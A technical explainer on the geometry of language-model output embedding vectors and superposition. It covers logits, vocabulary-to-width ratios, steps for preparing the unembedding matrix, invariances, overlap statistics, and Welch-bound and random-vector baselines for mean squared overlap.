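# The geometry of output embedding vectors and superposition in language models

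## What output vectors do and what superposition means

A language model predicts the next token in a text from the tokens before it. Tokens are words, parts of words, punctuation marks and the like, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them. Most current language models are transformers, networks that represent the text so far as a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, and revise it layer by layer. After the last layer, a matrix turns the hidden state into one score per token. Each token's row in this matrix is its output vector. A typical model has far more tokens than the hidden state has numbers, so the output vectors cannot all be at right angles to one another. Some researchers take the resulting overlap as evidence of superposition, in which a network represents more things than it has dimensions, and as part of the reason larger models predict text better.

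### From hidden state to probabilities

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, ends much as its successors do. Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, added a normalisation step after the final block of layers. It brings the hidden state to a standard scale, so that an unusually long hidden state does not inflate every score. Call the result h, and call the output vector of token i wᵢ. The token's score, or logit, is the inner product of the two:

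zᵢ = wᵢ · h

To compute it, multiply the two lists of numbers entry by entry and add up the products. Doing this for every token at once means multiplying h by the output matrix W, whose rows are the output vectors. (W also goes by the names "unembedding matrix" and "language-model head".) A function called softmax then turns the n logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

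The exponentials make every term positive, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1. For example, three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0 get probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Training adjusts W and the rest of the network to lower the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a large amount of text.

This arrangement is older than GPT-2. *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models* (Press and Wolf, 2016) describes the same scores and softmax for recurrent networks, an earlier design that reads text one word at a time. Press and Wolf expected interchangeable words to have similar rows, because such words should get similar scores.

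Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 102, 101 and 100 give the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0 (67%, 24% and 9%). Subtracting the same vector from every row of the output matrix W shifts every logit by the same amount and leaves the predictions unchanged. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (Kadav, Flores and colleagues, 2026) uses this to compress output matrices with less damage. Google's Gemma 4 is an exception because it applies a nonlinear function to its logits before the softmax, so shifting them all equally before that step changes the probabilities.

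### Vocabulary size, width and overlap

The vocabulary size n and the width m determine the shape of W. The width is the number of entries in the hidden state and in each output vector. The smallest GPT-2 has n = 50,257 and m = 768, so its output matrix holds 38.6 million numbers, about a third of the 117 million parameters that Radford and colleagues list for the model. Their largest version has the same vocabulary and a width of 1,600. Kadav and colleagues collected the dimensions of newer models from published configurations.

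| Model | Vocabulary size n | Width m | Tokens per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 50,257 | 768 | 65 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 129,280 | 7,168 | 18 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 202,048 | 5,120 | 39 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 201,088 | 2,880 | 70 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 248,320 | 2,560 | 97 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 262,144 | 2,560 | 102 |

The number n need not exceed m. *MiniGPT* (2026) describes a small GPT that reads Shakespeare character by character, with 65 possible tokens and a width of 384, so every token could have a direction entirely to itself.

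A transformer also needs an input matrix to turn each incoming token into a vector, and this matrix normally has the same n × m shape. A model with tied embeddings uses one matrix for both input and output, while a model with untied embeddings has two, which adds n × m parameters. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-2 and Gemma tie their embeddings, while Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and DeepSeek-V3 do not. Qwen3 models tie them up to 4 billion parameters and untie them from 8 billion upwards. The vectors in a tied matrix serve both purposes, and either may have shaped the angles between them.

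The overlap of two output vectors is the cosine of the angle between them:

overlap(i, j) = (wᵢ · wⱼ) / (‖wᵢ‖ ‖wⱼ‖)

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. To see what it does to predictions, suppose that h points straight along wⱼ and so favours token j. If wᵢ is as long as wⱼ and overlaps it by 0.1, token i gets a tenth of token j's logit, whether or not anything in the text called for token i. Where that extra signal is unwanted, it is interference. It need not be unwanted: if the two tokens are "cat" and "Cat", some sharing is probably useful.

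A space of m dimensions can hold at most m directions at right angles to one another. GPT-2 small has 50,257 output vectors in 768 dimensions, so some of them must overlap, as would 50,257 random vectors. The size of the overlaps can also change without affecting the model's predictions. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but adding (10, 10) to every row of the output matrix leaves the predictions unchanged and turns these vectors into (11, 10) and (10, 11), which have an overlap of 0.995.

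### The two conditions for superposition

Superposition is a claim about features. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog", though researchers have not settled on a stricter definition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, offered three candidates and did not commit themselves firmly to any. They did commit to a picture of how a network stores features, namely as directions. If feature i has the value fᵢ and the direction vᵢ, the hidden state is the sum

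h = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + …

When a model represents more features than it has dimensions, some feature directions must overlap, so one active feature looks like a faint activation of others. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data and showed that the networks represent features this way when the features are sparse, meaning that each one is rarely active. Sparsity reduces the interference because overlapping features are seldom active at the same time.

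Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, turned the idea into a definition with two conditions, which the survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, also adopts. A set of features is in superposition if:

1. the direction of each feature has a non-zero inner product with the direction of at least one other feature in the set (interference);
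2. one and the same decoder, a function that takes h and returns an estimate of every feature, recovers each of them to within a chosen tolerance (recoverability).

The score for recovery is R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the estimate) / (variance of the feature). It is 1 when the decoder is always right, and 0 when it does only as well as always guessing the feature's average. For a tolerance ε, every feature in the set must reach an R² of at least 1 − ε.

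The first condition excludes features that share neurons without interfering. For example, Shi and colleagues take two features at right angles and rotate both by 45 degrees. Every neuron, meaning every coordinate of h, now responds to both features, but they don't interfere because their directions are still at right angles. The second condition excludes plain loss of information. If three features all had the same direction, they would overlap as much as vectors can, but we could recover only their sum from h.

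Elhage and colleagues also give a purely algebraic test, under which a representation is in superposition if the matrix of inner products between its feature directions has no inverse. This is true whenever there are more directions than dimensions. If each token counts as a feature, the output matrix of GPT-2 small meets this test even before training, when every row is random. A useful definition of superposition for output vectors must therefore rely almost entirely on the recovery condition.

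### Three features in a plane

The smallest example with any geometry in it has three features and two dimensions. Shi and colleagues place three directions of length 1 at 120 degrees to one another:

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), v₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

Each pair has an overlap of −1/2. The decoder takes the inner product of h with each direction and sets negative results to zero (ReLU).

If only the first feature is active, with value t > 0, then h = t v₁ and the three inner products are t, −t/2 and −t/2. Setting the negative ones to zero leaves t, 0 and 0, which are the correct feature values. By symmetry, the same is true for the other two features, so a plane can hold three features whose values can be recovered exactly, as long as only one is active at a time.

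When all three features are active with the same value t, h = t(v₁ + v₂ + v₃) = 0. The hidden state is also 0 when no features are active, so no decoder can tell the two cases apart.

When two features are active at value t, the inner products are t/2, t/2 and −t. The ReLU decoder identifies the right pair but outputs half the true value for each. A better decoder subtracts the smallest of the three inner products from each and multiplies the results by 2/3, which gives t, t and 0. This decoder is exact whenever at least one feature is inactive.

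Whether these three features count as being in superposition depends on how often they are active and which decoder is used. Suppose each is on (value 1) or off (value 0) independently of the others. If each is on 1% of the time, the ReLU decoder reaches an R² of 0.995. At 10%, it reaches 0.94 and the better decoder reaches 0.99. At 50%, the ReLU decoder reaches only 0.25. A linear decoder, which can only take weighted sums and add constants, never exceeds 2/3, however rare the features are. With a tolerance of 0.05, the features therefore count as being in superposition at 1% with the ReLU decoder, at 10% only with the better decoder, and never with a linear decoder.

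The same three vectors behave differently as the output vectors of a three-token model. If h = 4v₁, the logits are 4, −2 and −2, and softmax gives the first token 99.5%. If h = 0, each token gets one third. The feature decoder could not resolve the collision at h = 0, but here h = 0 gives the correct probabilities when the three tokens are equally likely to come next. A language model has to produce the right probabilities but need not recover a separate value for each token. To apply the definition of superposition to output vectors, we first have to say what "recovered" means for a token.

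### Why the output matrix attracts study

The definition assumes that the features and their directions are known. Researchers build them into toy models, but nobody has a list of them for a trained language model, and Shi and colleagues describe how hard it is to compile one. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to reconstruct each hidden state from a few directions. On several common tests, autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones. A good score is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own feature directions.

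The output matrix avoids this problem because its rows are labeled. Row i belongs to token i, and the tokenizer maps that token to a piece of text. Anyone can inspect the matrix of an open-weight model, one whose developers publish its trained parameters. Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation, for instance, links to all the original checkpoints. The matrix also serves the same function in a recurrent network from 2016 as in a transformer from 2026, so researchers can use it to compare models that share little else.

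In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) relied on these advantages to argue that language models are in strong superposition, meaning that nearly all features are represented in the hidden space and share it with others. They treated each token as a feature, which they call a "naive mapping", and measured the overlaps between output vectors in four model families. Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, measured overlaps between input vectors across dozens of models and interpreted them differently. Guha treats overlaps clustered tightly around zero as a sign of superposition and a clearly positive average as evidence against it, since the vectors are then no longer distinguishable directions. Prieto and colleagues complicate both interpretations by pointing out that overlap can help recovery when features tend to occur together, so a large overlap is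 not always harmful.

The overlaps between output vectors might show that a model uses superposition, or only that many vectors share a small space, which is also true of random vectors. This matters because Liu and colleagues use the overlaps to explain why wider models have lower loss. They argue that typical squared overlaps shrink in proportion to 1/m, where m is the model's width, and that the part of the loss caused by interference shrinks with them. Doubling the width should therefore halve that part of the loss.

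## Preparing the matrix and computing the overlaps

Two people can measure the overlaps of the same model and get different numbers, because several choices come before the first cosine. Liu and colleagues kept their procedure short. They downloaded each output matrix from Hugging Face, divided every row by its length and took the absolute cosines of all pairs. They list no step for unused rows, for the final normalisation layer or for the average vector. A fuller procedure has five steps:

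1. Load the output matrix and check its shape.
2. Drop the rows that belong to no token, and decide what to do about tokens that hardly occurred in training.
3. Multiply the learned gain of the final normalisation layer into the rows.
4. Subtract the average row.
5. Scale every row to length 1 and compute the statistics.

Steps 3 and 4 change the cosines without changing any prediction, so they need the most justification.

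### Finding the right matrix

If the embeddings are untied, the overlaps should be computed from the output matrix, not the input one, because training treats the two differently. Land and Bartolo (2024) explain the difference in *Fishing for Magikarp*, a study of tokens that rarely or never appear in the training data. Every output vector affects the prediction at every training step, so every step moves all of them. Apart from weight decay, which shrinks parameters slightly at each step, an untied input vector is updated only when its token occurs in the text. The input vector of an unused token therefore shrinks towards zero or stays near its starting value, while its output vector keeps moving. Overlaps between input vectors, such as those Guha measured, need not match the overlaps between output vectors.

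The rows of W should have length m, the model's width, but in Meta's OPT-350m the hidden state h has 1,024 entries and the output vectors have only 512. A projection matrix P shortens h before the scoring, so the logits are W(Ph), which equals (WP)h. Any invertible change to W can be undone in P, leaving the logits the same, so the cosines of W alone are arbitrary and the overlaps should be computed from WP instead. The rows of WP have 1,024 entries but span at most 512 dimensions. A plot of overlap against width should therefore place this model at 512, because a 1/m law would predict half as much overlap at 1,024.

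Some models also add a bias, a fixed number for each token, to the logits. Land and Bartolo list GPT-J 6B and Phi-2 among them. A bias can make a token more likely in every context, but the cosines between output vectors don't include it.

### Rows without a trained token

Developers often round the number of rows up to a multiple that suits their hardware. The extra rows belong to no token, so they should be removed. You can find them by comparing the number of rows with the size of the tokenizer's vocabulary.

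Tokens that exist in the tokenizer but hardly occur in the training text are a harder case. They arise because developers build the tokenizer separately from the model, often from different data. GPT-2's tokenizer, for instance, has a token for "SolidGoldMagikarp", and Land and Bartolo found it under-trained in GPT-J 6B and Phi-2, which use the same tokenizer. To find such tokens, they ranked each model's vocabulary by a measure computed from the embeddings and tested the most suspicious 2%. They used three prompts to try to make the model repeat each token, and counted the token as under-trained if its probability stayed below 1% in all of them.

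Typically 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary failed the test. The count was 49 of 50,257 tokens in GPT-2 Medium, 3,161 of 256,000 in Gemma 2B and 2,450 of 151,646 in Qwen1.5 32B. The 2% cut-off misses few cases, at least in OLMo v1.7 7B. Testing 49,575 of that model's tokens found 191 under-trained ones, and testing only the top 993 found 175.

Unused tokens matter for the overlaps because their output vectors tend to resemble one another. Each training step pushes the vector of every wrong token away from the current hidden state, in proportion to the probability the model gave that token. A token that is never the right answer is only ever pushed away. Land and Bartolo therefore expect the vectors of unused tokens to share a direction, which lets the model give all of them very low logits at once.

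Suppose a fraction f of the rows all point exactly the same way. Pairs of these rows make up about f² of all pairs and have a squared overlap of 1, so they add about f² to the mean squared overlap. For f = 1%, that is 0.0001. This is a minor error in a model of width 768, where 1/m is 0.0013. At width 7,168, where 1/m is 0.00014, it would raise a mean squared overlap of that size by 72%. The 1.6% of tokens that failed in Qwen1.5 32B could add at most 0.00026, which exceeds 1/m at any width above about 3,800. Because 1/m falls with width and f² does not, a few unused tokens can distort the measured relationship between overlap and width.

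Whether to delete under-trained tokens depends on the purpose of the analysis. They take part in the softmax like any other token, but their vectors reveal little about how the model arranges tokens it has learned. It is best to report the statistics with and without them.

The method of finding them also matters. For tied models, Land and Bartolo rank tokens by the cosine between their output vector and the average vector of known unused tokens. This finds faulty tokens well, but deleting rows because of their cosines lowers the measured overlap by construction. In untied models, filtering by the length of the input vector avoids this problem. In OLMo v1.7 7B, that length tracked how often a token occurred in training across ten orders of magnitude. But the length also depends on how the developers applied weight decay, and the first version of OLMo was trained with none on its embeddings.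 For tied models, the prompting test or a count of tokens in a sample of the training text is a safer filter.

### Two changes that leave every probability alone

The table shows three versions of a model with tokens a, b and c. The first row gives the original output vectors, with hidden state h = (2, 1). The second row adds (1, 1) to every output vector. The third row replaces every output vector (x, y) with (x + y, y) and changes the hidden state from (h₁, h₂) to (h₁, h₂ − h₁) to compensate.

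| Version | Vectors of a, b, c | h | Logits | Overlap a, b | Overlap a, c | Overlap b, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 1) | (2, 1) | 2, 1, −1 | 0 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| One vector added | (2, 1), (1, 2), (0, 2) | (2, 1) | 5, 4, 2 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| Linear change | (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) | (2, −1) | 2, 1, −1 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |

All three versions give the tokens probabilities of about 71%, 26% and 4%, and their probabilities would match for any other hidden state too. But a and b are at right angles in the original, a and c are at right angles after the linear change, and no two vectors are at right angles after the addition.

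Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, write both changes in one line:

wᵢ → A wᵢ + β,  h → A⁻ᵀ h

Here A is any invertible matrix, β is any vector, and A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of A's inverse. The two matrices cancel in the inner product, and β adds the same amount to every logit. Since the training loss depends only on the probabilities, Park and colleagues conclude that it cannot identify one inner product as the right one, so there is no obvious reason for ordinary cosines to reflect meaning. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the same freedom to choose A and β.

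How damaging this is depends on which changes a real network permits. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) propose that a claim about a model must hold under every parameter change that the architecture allows and that leaves the model's function intact. Rotations, reflections and uniform scaling are the only linear changes that preserve cosines. Yao and colleagues accept that the angles in a particular trained matrix are facts, but only about that one set of parameters. A more general claim requires showing that the angles are stable across random seeds and training runs.

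### What the final normalisation layer fixes

Many current models end with RMS normalisation, which works in two stages. It first divides the hidden state x by the root of its mean squared entry. The result, x̂, has length √m in every context (apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero). It then multiplies each entry k by a learned number gₖ, the gain. The logit of token i is therefore

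zᵢ = wᵢ₁g₁x̂₁ + wᵢ₂g₂x̂₂ + … + wᵢₘgₘx̂ₘ

The gain can count as part of the hidden state or as part of the output vector. Doubling g₁ and halving the first column of W leaves the predictions unchanged but changes the cosines between the rows of W, so the raw cosines fail the test that Yao and colleagues propose. Multiplying the gain into the rows removes this ambiguity, because the cosines then depend only on the products wᵢₖgₖ. The effect can be large. With a gain of (3, 1), the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) become (3, 1) and (3, −1), and their cosine rises from 0 to 0.8.

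This step also removes most of the freedom in A. Suppose two models have the same width, both end in RMS normalisation, and give the same probabilities in every context. Once we multiply the gains into each output matrix and subtract its average row, both models' logits average to zero, so they must be equal. If the rows span all m dimensions, a fixed linear map must then connect the two models' vectors x̂. These vectors always have length √m, so if the contexts are varied enough, the map must be a rotation or reflection, which also preserves the cosines.

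After steps 3 and 4, the overlaps no longer depend on an arbitrary choice of basis. The general change A that Park and colleagues describe is algebraically valid, but it requires hidden states that a network ending in RMS normalisation usually cannot produce. Inside the attention layers, however, where the model compares vectors called queries and keys, Yao and colleagues show that ordinary dot-product attention does allow any invertible change of basis. Cosines between keys are therefore arbitrary, unlike cosines between properly prepared output vectors.

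GPT-2 uses layer normalisation, which also subtracts the average entry of x, so the entries of x̂ add up to zero. Once the gain has been multiplied in, adding the same number to every entry of a row therefore doesn't change the row's dot product with x̂, and one should subtract each row's average entry from it. Layer normalisation also adds a learned vector to the hidden state, which has the same effect on the logits as a fixed bias for each token.

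The argument covers models with identical predictions. Two training runs from different random starts produce slightly different predictions, so the argument does not guarantee that their overlaps will be close. It also does not guarantee that tokens at right angles are unrelated in meaning. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* offers a partial reason to expect some such connection. It accepts that the training objective does not determine the inner product, but argues that gradient descent, the usual training method, can favour solutions in which independent concepts are almost at right angles under the ordinary inner product.

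### Subtracting the average row

Step 4 subtracts the average row, w̄ = (w₁ + … + wₙ)/n, from each wᵢ. Adding the same vector to every row beforehand would not change the result. There is a strong reason for this step when the overlaps are supposed to measure interference, because a component that all output vectors share cannot make the model confuse one token with another, but it can make every cosine large. Trained output vectors often have such a component.

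The vector added to every row must be subtracted before the rows are scaled to length 1, because dividing each row by its own length leaves different multiples of that vector in rows of different lengths.

Subtracting any weighted average whose weights add up to 1, such as one that weights tokens by their frequency, would also remove the added vector. With equal weights, a token that never occurs counts as much as "the", which is another reason to deal with unused tokens first. Gemma 4 again needs separate treatment because the subtraction would change its predictions.

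Unlike subtracting the average, removing the first principal component, the direction along which the rows vary most, changes the predictions because it deletes real differences between logits. Land and Bartolo tried both methods when they looked for under-trained tokens. In Gemma 2B they confirmed 3,161 such tokens with the unaltered vectors, 3,310 after subtracting the average and 2,889 after removing the first component. Across seven models, neither method was consistently better. Subtracting the average can matter much more when measuring overlap. Overlaps computed without the subtraction are still worth reporting as well, because Liu and colleagues did not subtract the average when they computed their figures.

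### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues choose a causal inner product, which puts the directions of causally separable concepts at right angles. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely without the other. For example, a word can change from English to French without changing from male to female.

Finding it directly would require the directions of very many concepts. Park and colleagues instead assume that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the values of two separable concepts are uncorrelated. This leads to a family of inner products with m free parameters. They have no principle for fixing those parameters and take the simplest choice:

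⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Σ⁻¹ v

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the output vectors, which records how their entries vary together. This amounts to whitening: subtract the average row, then stretch and squeeze the space until the vectors vary equally in all directions. If someone changes the output vectors by A and β, Σ changes too and exactly cancels the effect. The result is therefore immune to both invariances, whatever the final normalisation layer does.

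They tested it on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B. Most pairs of concepts were nearly at right angles, and the exceptions mostly involved related concepts, such as two pairs of languages. They also used Σ⁻¹ to turn the male-to-female direction into a change to the hidden state. After "Long live the", a large enough change made "queen" the most likely next word instead of "king".

Right angles are weak evidence here, though. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that the orthogonality appears almost everywhere, even where it should not. Ma and Wolfinger (2026) say in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* that this includes random sets of concepts with no meaning.

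The problem is worse for mean squared overlaps. In the three-token example, whitening gives an overlap of −0.5 for every pair in all three versions, but only because it gives −0.5 for any three vectors in a plane whose tips do not lie on one line. In general, whitening forces the vectors to spread evenly over all m dimensions. If the whitened rows had equal lengths, their mean squared overlap would be exactly (n − m)/(m(n − 1)), whatever the model had learned. For the smallest GPT-2 this is 0.00128, close to 1/m. Unequal lengths allow some variation, but a measurement that comes out near 1/m by construction cannot test whether overlaps follow a 1/m law.

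Whitening is more useful for questions about particular tokens. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) whitened the output vectors of Gemma 2B to see whether they separate animals from plants, then birds from fish. They also repeated the analysis without whitening, which is a good check for any result of this kind, and reached similar conclusions.

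### Scaling the rows and avoiding the list of pairs

Step 5 divides each prepared row by its length, which discards information that matters for predictions. Suppose token a has the vector (1, 0) and token b has (2, 2), so their overlap is 0.71. The hidden state h = (1, 0) points exactly along a's vector, but the logits are 1 for a and 2 for b, so b gets 73% of the probability. In Ma and Wolfinger's geometric description, each token has the highest logit in one region of the hidden space, and the borders between regions depend on the output vectors' directions and lengths and on any bias. Overlaps should therefore come with a summary of the row lengths.

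The vocabulary of the smallest GPT-2 contains about 1.26 billion pairs of tokens. The full table of overlaps would hold 2.5 billion numbers and take up about 10 gigabytes at four bytes each. Liu and colleagues processed their tables in batches of 8,192 vectors. They recorded the mean and variance of the absolute overlaps and added the variance to the square of the mean to get the mean squared overlap.

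There is a shortcut that gives the same number. Let U be the matrix of scaled rows. The table of overlaps is UUᵀ, with n rows and n columns. The much smaller matrix S = UᵀU has only m rows and m columns, or about 590,000 entries for the smallest GPT-2. Write ‖S‖² for the sum of the squared entries of S (the squared Frobenius norm). Then

‖UUᵀ‖² = trace(UUᵀUUᵀ) = trace(UᵀUUᵀU) = ‖S‖²

because moving a factor from one end of a product to the other does not change the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. The left side adds up all squared overlaps, including the overlap of each token with itself. Those n self-overlaps are all 1, so subtract them and divide by the number of ordered pairs:

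mean squared overlap = (‖S‖² − n) / (n(n − 1))

The mean overlap is even simpler. If s is the sum of all scaled rows, then ‖s‖² is the sum of all overlaps, again including the n self-overlaps:

mean overlap = (‖s‖² − n) / (n(n − 1))

The three vectors at 120 degrees make an easy check because every pair has overlap −1/2. S has 3/2 in both diagonal entries and 0 elsewhere, so ‖S‖² = 4.5 and the mean squared overlap is (4.5 − 3)/6 = 0.25, which is the square of −1/2. The vectors add up to zero, so the mean overlap is (0 − 3)/6 = −1/2.

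Computing S takes n/m times fewer multiplications than computing the full table, or about 65 times fewer for the smallest GPT-2. The shortcut also works when tokens are weighted by frequency. If token i has frequency pᵢ and Sₚ = Σpᵢuᵢuᵢᵀ, the average squared overlap of two different tokens, weighted by the product of their frequencies, is (‖Sₚ‖² − Σpᵢ²)/(1 − Σpᵢ²). The weighting prevents thousands of rare tokens from dominating the result.

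The mean absolute overlap and the maximum have no such formula. A random sample of pairs gives a good estimate of the mean absolute overlap, but finding the exact maximum requires searching all the pairs, block by block.

### Choosing a statistic

The statistics can lead to sharply different conclusions. The table compares three artificial arrangements of 50,257 unit vectors in 768 dimensions. In the first, the directions are random, and in the second, they are random except for a shared component that makes up a tenth of each vector's squared length. In the third, the tokens fall into 768 bundles of about 65, where vectors in the same bundle are identical and vectors in different bundles are at right angles.

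| Arrangement | Mean | Mean absolute | Mean squared | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 0.00 | 0.029 | 0.0013 | about 0.22 |
| Random with a shared component | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.011 | about 0.30 |
| Identical vectors in bundles | 0.0013 | 0.0013 | 0.0013 | 1 |

The mean overlap is almost exactly the squared length of the average of the unit vectors, so it detects a shared direction. It is of little use for anything else, because positive and negative overlaps cancel and the mean can be near zero even when some overlaps are very large. It cannot fall below −1/(n − 1).

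The mean absolute overlap is easy to interpret as the typical size of an overlap, but it gives little weight to rare large overlaps. The bundled arrangement therefore scores far lower than the random one, even though a model with bundled vectors would always give tokens in the same bundle the same logit.

The mean squared overlap gives large overlaps more weight and takes little compute. Liu and colleagues also have a theoretical reason to use it. They approximate the loss for a hidden state that points along one token's output vector. Positive and negative overlaps largely cancel in the first-order terms, leaving a small remainder that they attribute to the data, so the squared overlaps are the first terms that should depend on width. But the mean squared overlap can be near 1/m for both the random arrangement and the bundled one, so a value near 1/m does not show whether a model can tell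 the tokens apart.

The maximum overlap exposes the bundles, but it depends on a single pair, so two unused tokens with nearly identical vectors can push it close to 1 even if the rest of the vocabulary is well spread. A more robust approach is to find each token's largest overlap with any other token and report the median and upper percentiles of those values. These statistics would all be 1 in the bundled arrangement, but two such unused tokens would hardly affect them.

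## The overlaps to expect without any learning

To judge whether a mean squared overlap of 0.0013 is small, we need to compare it with what other arrangements of 50,257 vectors in 768 dimensions would give. Two useful comparisons are the lowest value that any arrangement can reach and the value for random directions, which is roughly where training starts. Both are close to 1/m.

### The lowest possible mean squared overlap

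The rows of U are the n output vectors scaled to length 1. The small matrix S = UᵀU has m eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₘ, none of them negative. Each is the amount of the vectors' total squared length that lies along one of m perpendicular directions. Since each vector has length 1, the eigenvalues add up to n. Their squares add up to ‖S‖², the sum of all squared overlaps, including self-overlaps.

If the sum of the eigenvalues is fixed, the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal. This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

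n² = (λ₁ + … + λₘ)² ≤ m(λ₁² + … + λₘ²) = m‖S‖²

So ‖S‖² is at least n²/m. Subtracting the n self-overlaps gives

total squared overlap ≥ n²/m − n = n(n − m)/m

and dividing by the n(n − 1) ordered pairs gives

mean squared overlap ≥ (n − m) / (m(n − 1))

Lloyd Welch published the underlying inequality in 1974 for designing signals that share a communication channel. *Geometry of the Welch Bounds* (Datta, Howard and Cochran, 2009) proves it with eigenvalues in this way and shows that only tight frames reach the minimum. In a tight frame all m eigenvalues equal n/m, so the vectors cover every direction of the space equally.

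Vectors can cover the space equally without being far apart. The table shows three ways to place four vectors in a plane, where the minimum is (4 − 2)/(2 × 3) = 1/3. The last column ignores signs.

| Angles of the four vectors | Eigenvalues of S | Mean squared overlap | Largest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0°, 45°, 90°, 135° | 2, 2 | 1/3 | 0.71 |
| 0°, 0°, 90°, 90° | 2, 2 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 0°, 0°, 0°, 90° | 3, 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

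The first two arrangements are both tight frames, although the second consists of two pairs of identical vectors. The 768 bundles in the earlier comparison of statistics also form a tight frame if they are equally large. A model can therefore have the lowest possible mean squared overlap and still be unable to distinguish some of its tokens.

### The lowest possible largest overlap

The largest squared overlap cannot be smaller than the average one. Taking the square root of the minimum above therefore gives a lower limit for the largest overlap, known as the Welch bound:

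largest overlap ≥ √((n − m) / (m(n − 1)))

For the smallest GPT-2 this is 0.036. For LLaMA-2 7B, which has 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, it is 0.015.

Strohmer and Heath show in *Grassmannian Frames with Applications to Coding and Communication* that a set of vectors reaches the Welch bound only if it is an equiangular tight frame, which is a tight frame where every pair has the same overlap, apart from its sign. The three vectors at 120 degrees are an example, since every pair overlaps by −1/2 and the bound for n = 3 and m = 2 is 1/2.

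An equiangular tight frame of n real vectors in m dimensions can exist only if n is at most m(m + 1)/2. Fickus and Mixon (2015) sketch the reason in *Tables of the existence of equiangular tight frames*. Each vector u gives an m × m matrix uuᵀ. The inner product of two such matrices is the squared overlap of their vectors, so it is the same for every pair and less than 1. This makes the matrices linearly independent. They all lie in the space of symmetric m × m matrices, which has m(m + 1)/2 dimensions, so there can be at most that many of them. In a plane the limit is three. Four vectors in a plane therefore cannot reach their Welch bound of 0.58, and the smallest possible value of their largest overlap is 0.71, as shown in the first row of the table.

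At width 768 the limit is 295,296, far above GPT-2's vocabulary size. But Fickus and Mixon also list the condition that the inverse of the Welch bound must be an odd whole number, unless there are exactly twice as many vectors as dimensions. The inverse is 27.9 for the smallest GPT-2 and 68.5 for LLaMA-2 7B, so neither model's output vectors could form an equiangular tight frame. At width 768 the inverse is always greater than √768 ≈ 27.7, so it would have to be at least 29, which rules out every equiangular tight frame of more than 8,837 vectors.

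Some widths allow arrangements that come close to the Welch bound. In 4,096 dimensions, there are 2,049 sets of 4,096 mutually perpendicular vectors such that any two vectors from different sets overlap by 1/64, or about 0.0156, ignoring sign. Eight of these sets provide 32,768 vectors, enough for LLaMA-2 7B's vocabulary, and their largest overlap is only slightly above the bound.

Welch also derived bounds on higher powers of the overlaps. Datta and colleagues point out that each of these bounds is informative only when n is large enough. For the next one, on fourth powers, n must exceed m(m + 1)/2. The vocabularies discussed here are no larger than that, so the bound puts no useful limit on their overlaps.

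### Random directions

Developers commonly initialise the output matrix with independent draws from a normal distribution centred on zero, which makes the directions of its rows uniformly random. The average squared overlap of two such rows is then exactly 1/m, however many rows there are. To show this, we can choose m perpendicular axes, with the first pointing along one row, and scale the other row to length 1. The squared overlap is the other row's squared component along the first axis. That row's squared components add up to 1 across the m axes, and they all have the same average because its direction is random, so each averages 1/m.

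Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, give the full distribution. If one vector points to the north pole of a sphere, the overlap ρ is the height of the other vector's tip above the equator. The probability density of ρ is proportional to

(1 − ρ²)^((m − 3)/2)

because horizontal slices through the sphere get smaller towards the poles. In hundreds of dimensions they shrink so fast that nearly all of the surface lies close to the equator, which means that nearly all pairs are close to right angles. The distribution is almost normal, with a standard deviation of 1/√m. The angle between two random vectors is therefore typically within about 2.1 degrees of a right angle at width 768, and within 0.9 degrees at width 4,096.

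The squared overlap follows a Beta distribution with parameters 1/2 and (m − 1)/2. This has

mean = 1/m,  variance = 2(m − 1) / (m²(m + 2))

Liu and colleagues use this distribution as their simplest model of evenly spread feature vectors. The standard deviation of a squared overlap is about 1.4/m, which is larger than its mean. But the average over all pairs hardly varies. Cai and colleagues note that the overlaps of random vectors are pairwise independent, so the variance of the average is the variance for one pair divided by the number of pairs. The smallest GPT-2 has 1.26 billion pairs, so the average has a standard deviation of 0.00000005.

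| | GPT-2 small | LLaMA-2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary size n | 50,257 | 32,000 |
| Width m | 768 | 4,096 |
| Lowest possible mean squared overlap | 0.00128 | 0.00021 |
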